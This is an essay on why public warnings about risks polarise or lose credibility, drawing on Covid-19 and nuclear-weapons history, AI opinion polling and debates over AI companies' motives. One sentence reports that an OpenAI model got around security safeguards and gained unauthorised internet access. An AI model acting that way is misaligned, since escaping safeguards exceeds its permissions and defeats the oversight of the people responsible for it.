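Opinion on Covid-19 divided along party lines within weeks, whereas opinion on climate change took decades to divide. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites two polls from that May. In one, 92% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. In the other, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus. The questions differed, and early outbreaks hit some heavily Democratic cities especially hard, so party cues may not account for the whole gap.

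Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted beliefs about Covid-19 treatments among the public and even among critical care doctors. A preference for partisan cable news contributed to the divide, while exposure to scientific research did not. If doctors take some of their medical beliefs from partisan television, other people probably do too.

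*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested how support for a COVID-19 plan depended on who proposed it. In August 2020, 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each read one of two plans. One focused on keeping infections down and included an 18-month lockdown. The other focused on economic recovery, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The researchers told each participant that the plan came from liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts with no party.

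People supported the same plan more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's did. Plans from experts or a coalition won broader support and divided liberals and conservatives less. Americans were not unusual in this, and party cues seem to have mattered more in Sweden, which has many parties and a reputation for consensus. In a second experiment that autumn, 2,463 of the Americans showed the same pattern when judging plans for sharing vaccines with other countries.

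People also liked and trusted experts about as much as their own side's politicians, and they supported plans more when they felt warmly towards whoever proposed them. After accounting for the plan, the proposer and each person's politics, Flores and colleagues found that these feelings explained only about 4% of the remaining differences in support.

The experiment doesn't show whether people were drawn to their own politicians or put off by the other side's, because either reaction could produce a gap in support between the two sides' plans. Each plan also had only one kind of proposer. In a real crisis, politicians soon comment on what the experts have said, so people hear from both.

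### Vaccine endorsements

Experiments that include a group given no cue can separate the second premise from the third. In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, Baxter-King and colleagues told some of the 14,946 Americans in their experiment that a well-known person had endorsed a vaccine. When that person was Donald Trump, Republicans became more willing to take it and Democrats less willing, so both premises held.

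*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) also found that an endorsement from someone's own political side can work. In the study, 387 unvaccinated Trump voters watched short videos. Those who saw Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a comparison group to say they intended to get it rather than that they didn't. For people who have rejected official advice, a politician they admire may therefore be a better messenger than anyone neutral.

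But people don't always follow cues from their own party. In April 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues tested endorsements again, this time on 7,249 unvaccinated people. Endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden made Democrats and Republicans alike less willing to get vaccinated, which the researchers had not expected. Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had little loyalty to the party, or they may have suspected that something was wrong with a vaccine if a president had to promote it.

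A warning that divides people can still raise total support. Suppose a warning from one party's leaders raises support for a law by 12 percentage points among their own supporters and lowers it by 6 among everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, national support rises by 3 points. That might satisfy a party that controls the government. But the United States can join a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so campaigners who want an international halt to AI development need support from both parties.

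### A scientific journal endorses a candidate

Experts keep their advantage only while people see them as nonpartisan. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

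*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, about three times the effect of a typical fear appeal. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, and the gap between the two groups grew to about three and a half times its previous size. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the journal's design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

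This loss of trust looks more like a reasoned response than irritation. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure that *Nature* had made one. Merely being reminded of politics should have annoyed both groups equally. Someone who thinks Trump handled the pandemic well and learns that *Nature* disagrees has some reason to conclude that the journal is ill-informed or biased.

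Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell much less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the endorsement had no detectable effect on whether they believed that people were causing climate change. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists in general.

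Participants answered right after reading about the endorsement, so how long the effect lasted is unknown. Zhang also tested the endorsement of a candidate rather than a policy. In an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. In a summary for other researchers, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang concluded that scientists need not stay silent on divisive issues, but that endorsing a candidate "may be one step too far". This evidence suggests that an AI researcher risks much less credibility by calling for compulsory safety tests than by endorsing a candidate.

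### Unwelcome facts seldom backfire

If people reacted against any claim that didn't suit their party, a warning could backfire even if no politician mentioned it. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to have found such a reaction. They told conservatives that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and the conservatives became more convinced that it did.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same reaction on many more subjects. According to Reason's *Facts Matter After All*, they tested corrections of 52 false statements on more than 10,000 people. They had great trouble finding it. People mostly moved towards the facts, even when these were awkward for their own side.

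This is a serious objection to the idea that warnings readily backfire, but it concerns a message's content more than who delivers it. Baxter-King and colleagues tested both during the same pandemic, in ten experiments with 85,191 responses in total. Political endorsements divided people, discouraged them or had no effect. Plain information about the vaccines and official guidance on masks had no effect in some experiments, but when they worked, they moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction by similar amounts. In two large experiments on mask guidance, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points between the parties.

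The mask guidance came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, which in 2021 was part of the Biden administration. So a message's link to one party's administration does not necessarily turn the other party's supporters against it. Perhaps people react more to a politician's name than to an agency's.

Information that moves both parties equally leaves them just as far apart. If 80% of one party and 50% of the other favour a precaution, and new facts persuade another 4% of each, the gap is still 30 points. Facts can increase support on a divided issue, but removing the division takes something else, such as a change in what the parties' politicians say.

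The third premise therefore holds only in some cases. People seldom react against a fact because it is unwelcome, but they sometimes react against a politician or institution they see as an opponent. These experiments covered vaccines, lockdowns and corrections, but none tested a warning about a new technology.

### AI opinion by party

Concern about AI did not follow party lines at first. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of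 independents and 29% of Republicans.

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict this. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported that in June 2025 about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. In *Study Report*, Travis M. surveyed 403 people that October for the website Clearer Thinking and found that political leaning did not predict how concerned they were about AI overall.

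The table puts the figures in order. A positive gap means that Democrats or liberals were more concerned.

| Question | Date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Same question (Anderson and Bishop) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
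| A technology will end the human race (YouGov) | February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| AI will end humanity (YouGov) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |

Republicans had been the more concerned party, but in the two years to June 2025 their concern dropped by 9 points while Democrats' rose by 5. The June poll took place as the two trends crossed, so its equal figures do not mean that party had no influence. The Clearer Thinking survey took place only four months later, so its result fits this explanation too.

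That survey, with a sample of 403, could have missed a small difference between the parties. It also measured politics with three overlapping questions, about how conservative people were in general, on economic matters and on social ones. When an analysis includes such similar questions together, each can look unimportant even if politics matters. Simpler comparisons in the same study partly ease this worry, because only two of the 16 concerns were noticeably linked to conservatism, and superintelligence was not one of them. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about AI causing inequality and about biased AI decisions.

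The gap in September 2026 may be narrower than the last row suggests, because "risks" can mean many things and Democrats worry more about several of them. In an early 2026 YouGov survey on technology in general, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on the environment, and 70% and 44% about its effect on economic inequality. The difference was only 9 points for concern about the end of the human race, and Republicans worried more than Democrats about moral values. A poll about AI and morality might have found conservatives more worried.

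People who agree about a technology's dangers may still disagree about what to do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Officials from the two parties expected similar harms and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so Republicans seem to have responded to the same events as everyone else.

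### Why liberals became more worried

YouGov's figures on concern about the end of humanity fit sorting much better than backlash. Nearly all of the change since 2023 came from liberals. Conservative concern fell by one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and it should have fallen further if three years of warnings had repelled conservatives.

The steady figure could still hide a backlash. AI became far more capable over those years, which might have made conservatives more worried too if there had been no backlash. Their concern about AI in daily life did fall between 2023 and 2025. YouGov also did not follow the same people over time, so some people who worried about AI may have stopped calling themselves conservative.

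The change of president in January 2025 is a plausible cause of the gap. Trump has embraced AI, which may reassure Republicans, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Two people who think AI is equally dangerous could therefore give a pollster different answers because only one of them trusts the government to manage it. This would also explain why Republicans were the more concerned party under Biden. But it can't explain why Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when their own party held the White House.

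Opinions of AI companies have also divided by party. According to Axios, which ranks corporate reputations each year with the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Democrats may fear AI partly because they see its makers as allies of Trump. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the administration by refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. So as of that spring, Republicans did not seem to see the company that warns most about AI as being on the Democrats' side. People may still distrust AI companies' warnings for other reasons, such as the companies' financial interests.

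Concerns about jobs and data centers could also have contributed to the gap between the parties. The Harris Poll found that 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Young people worry most about entry-level jobs and also lean left, so part of the gap may be generational. Opposition to data centers is widespread in both parties, but Democrats' greater concern for the environment gives them an extra reason to object.

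Such grievances could also raise concern about extinction. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people worried about one harm from AI tended to worry about the others, and a single general attitude accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. A liberal who comes to dislike AI because of electricity use or inequality may therefore be more likely to tell a pollster that it could end humanity, even without hearing a new argument about extinction.

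Elite cues are the hardest cause to assess because politicians have not split clearly along party lines over the risk of human extinction from AI. Senators from both parties took up Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, and many people probably saw it on X before any politician had commented, contrary to the first premise. This makes AI look less like climate change, where the warning became associated with one party, and more like Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, when opinion was starting to divide.

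An experiment could test the role of cues by attributing the same AI warning to a Democrat, a Republican, a scientist or no one. The next change of party in the White House will be another test. If Democrats are more worried mainly because a Republican is president, the gap between the parties should shrink or reverse when a Democrat takes office. If concern about AI risk has become part of being liberal, the gap should persist.

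## Warners who seem to have something to gain

A listener who can't check a warning may ask why someone is giving it. If a company about to sell shares to the public says its own product could kill everyone, she may suspect an advertisement. She may take the same warning more seriously from an engineer who gives it while quitting that company.

### Sincere but biased, or insincere

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on such suspicions, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main employer could clean up its waste quickly, at some financial risk, or slowly, at some risk to the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned whether he had previously sided with industry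 or with environmentalists. Some learned whether his audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer had an environmentalist past, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he was addressing environmentalists, participants thought he was insincere and suspected him of saying what the audience wanted to hear, which Wood calls a reporting bias. In both cases he persuaded them less than when the same speech contradicted the views suggested by his past or held by his audience.

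Listeners seem to look for the reason a speaker says something. If the statement helps his career or pleases his audience, they have less reason to think the facts led him to it. The facts become the more likely explanation when the statement could hurt his career or displease his audience.

A warner therefore has to overcome two separate doubts. Proof that an AI researcher is honest won't persuade a listener who thinks the researcher has spent too long among people who all believe the same thing, and proof of expertise won't persuade one who thinks the researcher's employer is lying. Wood also suspected that speaking against one's interest is persuasive only up to a point, because people may refuse to believe that the facts led someone to make an extreme claim, whoever makes it. That limit may apply to warnings of human extinction, which are about as extreme as claims get.

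Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in *Values in environmental research*, asking 494 Americans to rate an imaginary scientist on qualities such as honesty and competence. The scientist had studied BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Among participants who put economic growth ahead of public health, his rating fell by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale if he said he shared that priority and concluded that BPA was harmless, compared with a scientist who kept his values to himself. Concluding that BPA was harmful, against his stated values, removed this penalty but did not raise his rating above that of the scientist who kept his values to himself. Among participants who put public health first, it only reduced the penalty for favouring growth, from 1.16 points to 0.79.

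On average, the scientist scored about a point higher when he concluded that BPA caused harm than when he concluded that it didn't. People may find a warning more honest than reassurance, at least about an industrial chemical. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

Suspicion may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the "sleeper effect", in which a message changes opinions more after a delay than it did at first. One explanation is that people discount a message from a speaker whose motives they distrust, then remember the message but forget who gave it.

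### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that an insincere warner would lose too much by copying.

Suppose two AI companies both say they fear a catastrophe, but only one means it. A public act of caution would bring either company publicity worth $20 million. A real delay in training a model costs $100 million. The sincere company values the added safety at $150 million, and the insincere one at nothing. The table shows each company's net gain or loss in millions of dollars.

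| Act | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement | +20 | +20 |
| Delays a model it was ready to train | +70 | −80 |
| Announces a delay it had already planned for other reasons | +20 | +20 |

A sincere company and an insincere one would both sign a warning, so a signature doesn't distinguish them. Only the sincere company would choose a real delay. But outsiders may not be able to tell a real delay from one that was going to happen anyway, in which case announcing it doesn't show sincerity either.

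A warner's personal sacrifice shows only that they believe the warning. People have given up careers and fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism of a technology that both relies on the hype about it and adds to that hype. For example, a company may claim that its software can read people's emotions. A critic who accepts this claim and warns that nobody will be able to hide their feelings helps to advertise software that may not work.

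Others now use the word for warnings from the industry itself. Jones (2026) called such warnings self-promotion disguised as self-criticism in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) had already listed several ways in which talk of extinction might benefit AI companies. Such talk makes a company's technology sound powerful, which impresses the public and investors. It also gives executives influence over the rules and draws attention away from present disputes over issues such as copyright and surveillance.

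Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, focuses on investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and buyers at that price want to hear that the technology is extraordinary. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't accuse him of lying, but replies that a risk can be real and still help sell the product, whether or not anyone intends it to.

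In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball makes an accusation closer to knowledge bias. He argues that technology companies have spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Interviewers then assume that the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. Resigning does not answer this accusation, because an engineer who leaves a company keeps its assumptions.

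Politicians who want faster AI development complain instead that the warnings frighten people. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. That objection would apply even if every executive were sincere.

The supposed motives also conflict, because fear may attract investors but can put off customers and voters. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. A company that frightens the public to raise money risks its business, which makes its warning somewhat more credible than pure advertising.

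The suspicion that companies want rules to shut out rivals is harder to assess. Safety tests that cost $10 million would be a nuisance to Anthropic and could put a small competitor out of business. But a company with that aim would ask for rules expensive for newcomers and easy for itself, so the details of its proposals are better evidence of its motives than the fears it expresses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that executives probably dominate the debate because they were already rich and powerful, and that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating them.

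None of this shows how many people distrust the companies' warnings. The NBC figure can't show it, since a voter may dislike AI because she believes what the executives say about it. A better survey would give people the same warning from a company, a university and a former employee, and ask how honest and well informed each source seemed.

### What a motive can show

If a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A listener who thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe before hearing it should still think so afterwards. Critics are therefore wrong to conclude that a warning is false because the company "would say that anyway."

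A reader can also look for people who give the same warning without the same motive. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, warned about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the year before OpenAI was founded. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for Google, called an extinction risk above 10% "not unreasonable" on British television in September 2026, according to Ball. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that would destroy the AI companies' main business, so their warning makes little sense as advertising for those companies.

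These people have interests too, such as book sales, research grants and reputations staked on earlier predictions. They also know and read one another, so their agreement counts for less than the same number of independent opinions. It is still good evidence against the charge that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots, but weaker evidence against Ball's view that a whole community may have talked itself into the fear.

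### Signing, resigning and delaying

Signing the 2023 statement on extinction was weak evidence of the executives' sincerity, because it committed them to nothing and they went on building AI. The July 2026 open letter from AI company employees met the same objection. Critics accused the employees of virtue signalling and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

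Someone might sincerely sign a warning about a technology and still keep building it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome, while a slowdown by everyone might raise it. Such a company would refuse to stop alone and would ask for rules that bind all companies, but an insincere company would behave the same way.

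An employee who resigns to warn about a technology gives up a high salary and perhaps future shares, and may find it harder to get another job in the industry. Fame, speaking invitations or work for a campaign group can make up for part of this loss. But few people would make the exchange without believing what they said, so a resignation is fairly good evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic's training delay was a bigger sacrifice still, if it was what it seemed. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei said that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said the aim was to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American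 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he might extend the delay if progress on safety was disappointing.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research was continuing during the delay. He expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. He estimated that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

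Lifland's figure measures how much safety the delay added, but whether the delay is a credible signal depends on how much Anthropic gave up. A company could lose important customers by shipping a model six weeks late, even if the world gained only three days. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts their competitive position, but no outsider has estimated how much these six weeks cost Anthropic.

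One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway, which would put this case in the last row of the table. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Amodei wrote that the company has also given some independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Those evaluators could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

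OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay may have been just as expensive, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes, because a company that cared only about lawsuits might have done the same after such an incident.

### Two models held back

Companies have sometimes warned about a product while restricting its release, which loses them users but also makes the product sound powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. It published only a small version, saying that people could use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. News outlets ran headlines calling the model too dangerous to release, and some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

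OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young computer scientists had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, and no wave of misuse followed. So this probably wasn't another case of the preparedness paradox, with the restriction keeping people safe. The danger from this model was smaller than the headlines suggested.

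That doesn't prove the warning was marketing. OpenAI had said misuse was possible, not certain, and had described the staged release as an experiment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, which fits the critics' account, but it could have invested because of what the model could do, rather than the alarm about it.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The aim was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's motive is as open to suspicion as OpenAI's was with GPT-2, since calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. But this warning is much easier to check. When the model reports a flaw in a web browser, the browser's programmers can confirm for themselves whether it exists, whatever they think of Anthropic.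 By contrast, a flood of fake news would have been hard to trace to GPT-2.

### Scientists who take sides

Academic scientists have less to gain from warnings than companies do, but many fear that recommending a policy will make them look biased. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. According to Eos, the post had six versions, ranging from a plain fact about carbon dioxide levels to calls for particular measures, such as limiting emissions from coal plants.

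Wilson's credibility hardly changed between versions. It fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power stations, so people may have minded the policy more than his recommending one. His advocacy was also mild, since it consisted of one Facebook post. When the study came out in 2017, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to take it as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

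Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, tested stronger forms of advocacy. In their first experiment, 491 Americans compared a climate scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures. They thought the activist slightly less competent (*d* = 0.15) but agreed with the two about equally. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking a railway with one who only did research and taught. They rated the arrested scientist lower on expertise (5.4 versus 6.2 out of 7) and had less trust in that scientist's findings (6.7 versus 8.2 out of 10). They also had less trust in other scientists in the same field, but that difference was smaller.

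Participants rated the arrested scientist as less honest and sincere than the other one, and as caring slightly less about the environment, even though accepting arrest is a personal sacrifice that should at least have convinced them the scientist was sincere. Perhaps they disapproved of blocking trains and so gave the scientist lower ratings on everything. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the other scientist's description mentioned giving students "evidence-based information".

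An earlier experiment by Friedman, which Thürmer and colleagues discuss, had a more favorable result for activists. College students worried more about climate change after reading an article by a scientist who had been arrested for protesting, and did not think the scientist less credible. But those students leaned left and already supported environmental action, so a sacrifice may impress mainly people who approve of its purpose. If so, an AI researcher who gives up a salary would risk less credibility than one who blocks the entrance to a data center, even if their sacrifices were equally large.

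## Fear that leads to the wrong response: nuclear weapons

Misdirected mobilization occurs when people fully trust a warner but act on the warning in a way the warner didn't want. For example, if the police warn of burglaries and ask people to lock their doors, a man who takes the warning seriously might buy a gun instead. The police may consider that worse than if he had never heard the warning.

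After the Second World War, scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb campaigned to put it under international control. Five years later, the United States was developing a far more powerful bomb with strong public support, and at least one of the campaigners thought their warnings were partly to blame.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

*A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of the scientists' movement, describes the movement's three main claims: the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. The title of *One World or None*, a 1946 book of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others, summed up the choice as the contributors saw it.

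The scientists used fear deliberately. In *Fallout*, Boyer (1998) quotes the office manager of a Chicago group, who advised a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". The Nobel laureate chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you". A Chicago radio programme described the city after an atomic attack, with its dead unburied and troops keeping everyone out. In 1947 Reader's Digest imagined an explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. One of the magazine's editors asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article, which was to be as sensational as the facts "which are true or which could be true" would allow.

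Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, these messages nearly always ended with a remedy, which was to support international control of atomic energy. The officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal gave their names to a 1946 plan for such control. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, so it could work only if the Soviet Union took part.

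On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, with penalties that no country could veto. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* explains that the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the Americans would eventually give up their own bombs. Soviet diplomats demanded a rewrite, and the haggling continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

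The scientists had lost hope well before that. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, their crusade had clearly failed by the spring of 1947, and many were returning to weapons research. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, joked that they came back because the work was "just too exciting".

### Did the warnings feed the arms race?

In January 1950 President Truman approved developing the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer thinks the scientists' campaign helps explain why. It had convinced people that the bomb was terrifying, but not that diplomacy could protect them from it. Most Americans concluded that they would be safest if their country had more and bigger bombs than anyone else.

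Eugene Rabinowitch, who had been a prominent campaigner, came to the same view. In January 1951 he wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated" and had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". Lilienthal had warned in 1947 that fear was an unreliable ally. The critic Lewis Mumford had expected apathy instead, writing in 1946 that "the louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become". Apathy would have been a different failure from misdirected mobilization, because apathetic people don't act.

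A simpler explanation for the failure of international control is that neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted it enough. American leaders would not give up their bombs before inspections were working, and Soviet leaders wanted neither the inspectors nor a permanent American lead. In that case the Baruch Plan would have failed whatever the public felt. The abstract of *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) partly blames the scientists, who disagreed among themselves and never fully backed their own campaign.

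The governments' interests explain the plan's failure better than public fear does, but they don't explain why Americans welcomed the hydrogen bomb, a response that Boyer and Rabinowitch blamed on the campaign. The Soviet test is another obvious possible cause, since it could have made even Americans who had never heard a scientist speak want a bigger bomb. Boyer also mentions Soviet policy and the anti-Communist mood of the time. Public support can't have caused Truman's decision, because he had already made it when the public rallied behind it.

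Americans may not have changed their minds much. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons had held firm since 1945 and stood at 77%. Most people did not support a freeze by the United States alone. Someone with those views could have favoured international control in 1946, when an agreement seemed possible, and the hydrogen bomb in 1950, when it didn't. So the scientists' warnings clearly failed to stop the public from supporting an arms race, but there is little evidence that they caused that support.

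### Fallout and the freeze

Later warnings about nuclear weapons had more success. From 1954, American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific drew attention to fallout, the radioactive material that drifts back to earth after an explosion. Scientists warned that strontium 90, which causes cancer, was getting into grass, mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Officials played down the danger, but the public became deeply alarmed. Boyer thinks public pressure played a crucial part in bringing about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

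In the early 1980s the freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It was popular, but neither government adopted a freeze. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles soon known as "Star Wars". Boyer thinks the proposal undercut the campaign. Reagan didn't have to dispel people's fear of the missiles, because he was offering a different remedy for it, a huge military programme.

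| Campaign | Harm | Demand | What both sides had to accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1945–47 | A future atomic war | An international authority over atomic energy | Inspections and eventual disarmament | No agreement |
| Fallout, 1954–63 | Radioactive material already in milk and teeth | An end to nuclear tests | No tests above ground | Treaty in 1963 |
| Freeze, early 1980s | A future nuclear war | A halt to testing, production and deployment | No new weapons of any kind | No freeze |

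The fallout campaign was the only one of the three about a harm that had already reached people's homes. Its specific demand can't have been enough for it to succeed, because the freeze campaign had one too. The most important difference may be that governments gave up little by accepting a test ban. They could detect explosions in the open air from a distance, so they didn't have to admit inspectors, and they could keep improving their weapons by testing underground.

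The test ban also fits the view that governments do what suits them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war, so their leaders may have wanted an agreement regardless of strontium 90. Public pressure perhaps mattered mainly because governments could reach an agreement without giving up much, but three cases are too few to tell.

The treaty did more to reduce fallout than to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The arsenals kept growing, while public interest in nuclear weapons declined for much of the next 17 years. Once the tests were out of sight, campaigners could no longer point to fallout, the harm that had alarmed people most.

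### Why most people did nothing

Most Americans responded to the danger of nuclear war by carrying on as normal. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies on the subject and returned to it in a 1987 article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*. On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and those in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet Americans seldom worried about nuclear war, and most never signed a petition, gave money to a campaign or wrote to a politician.

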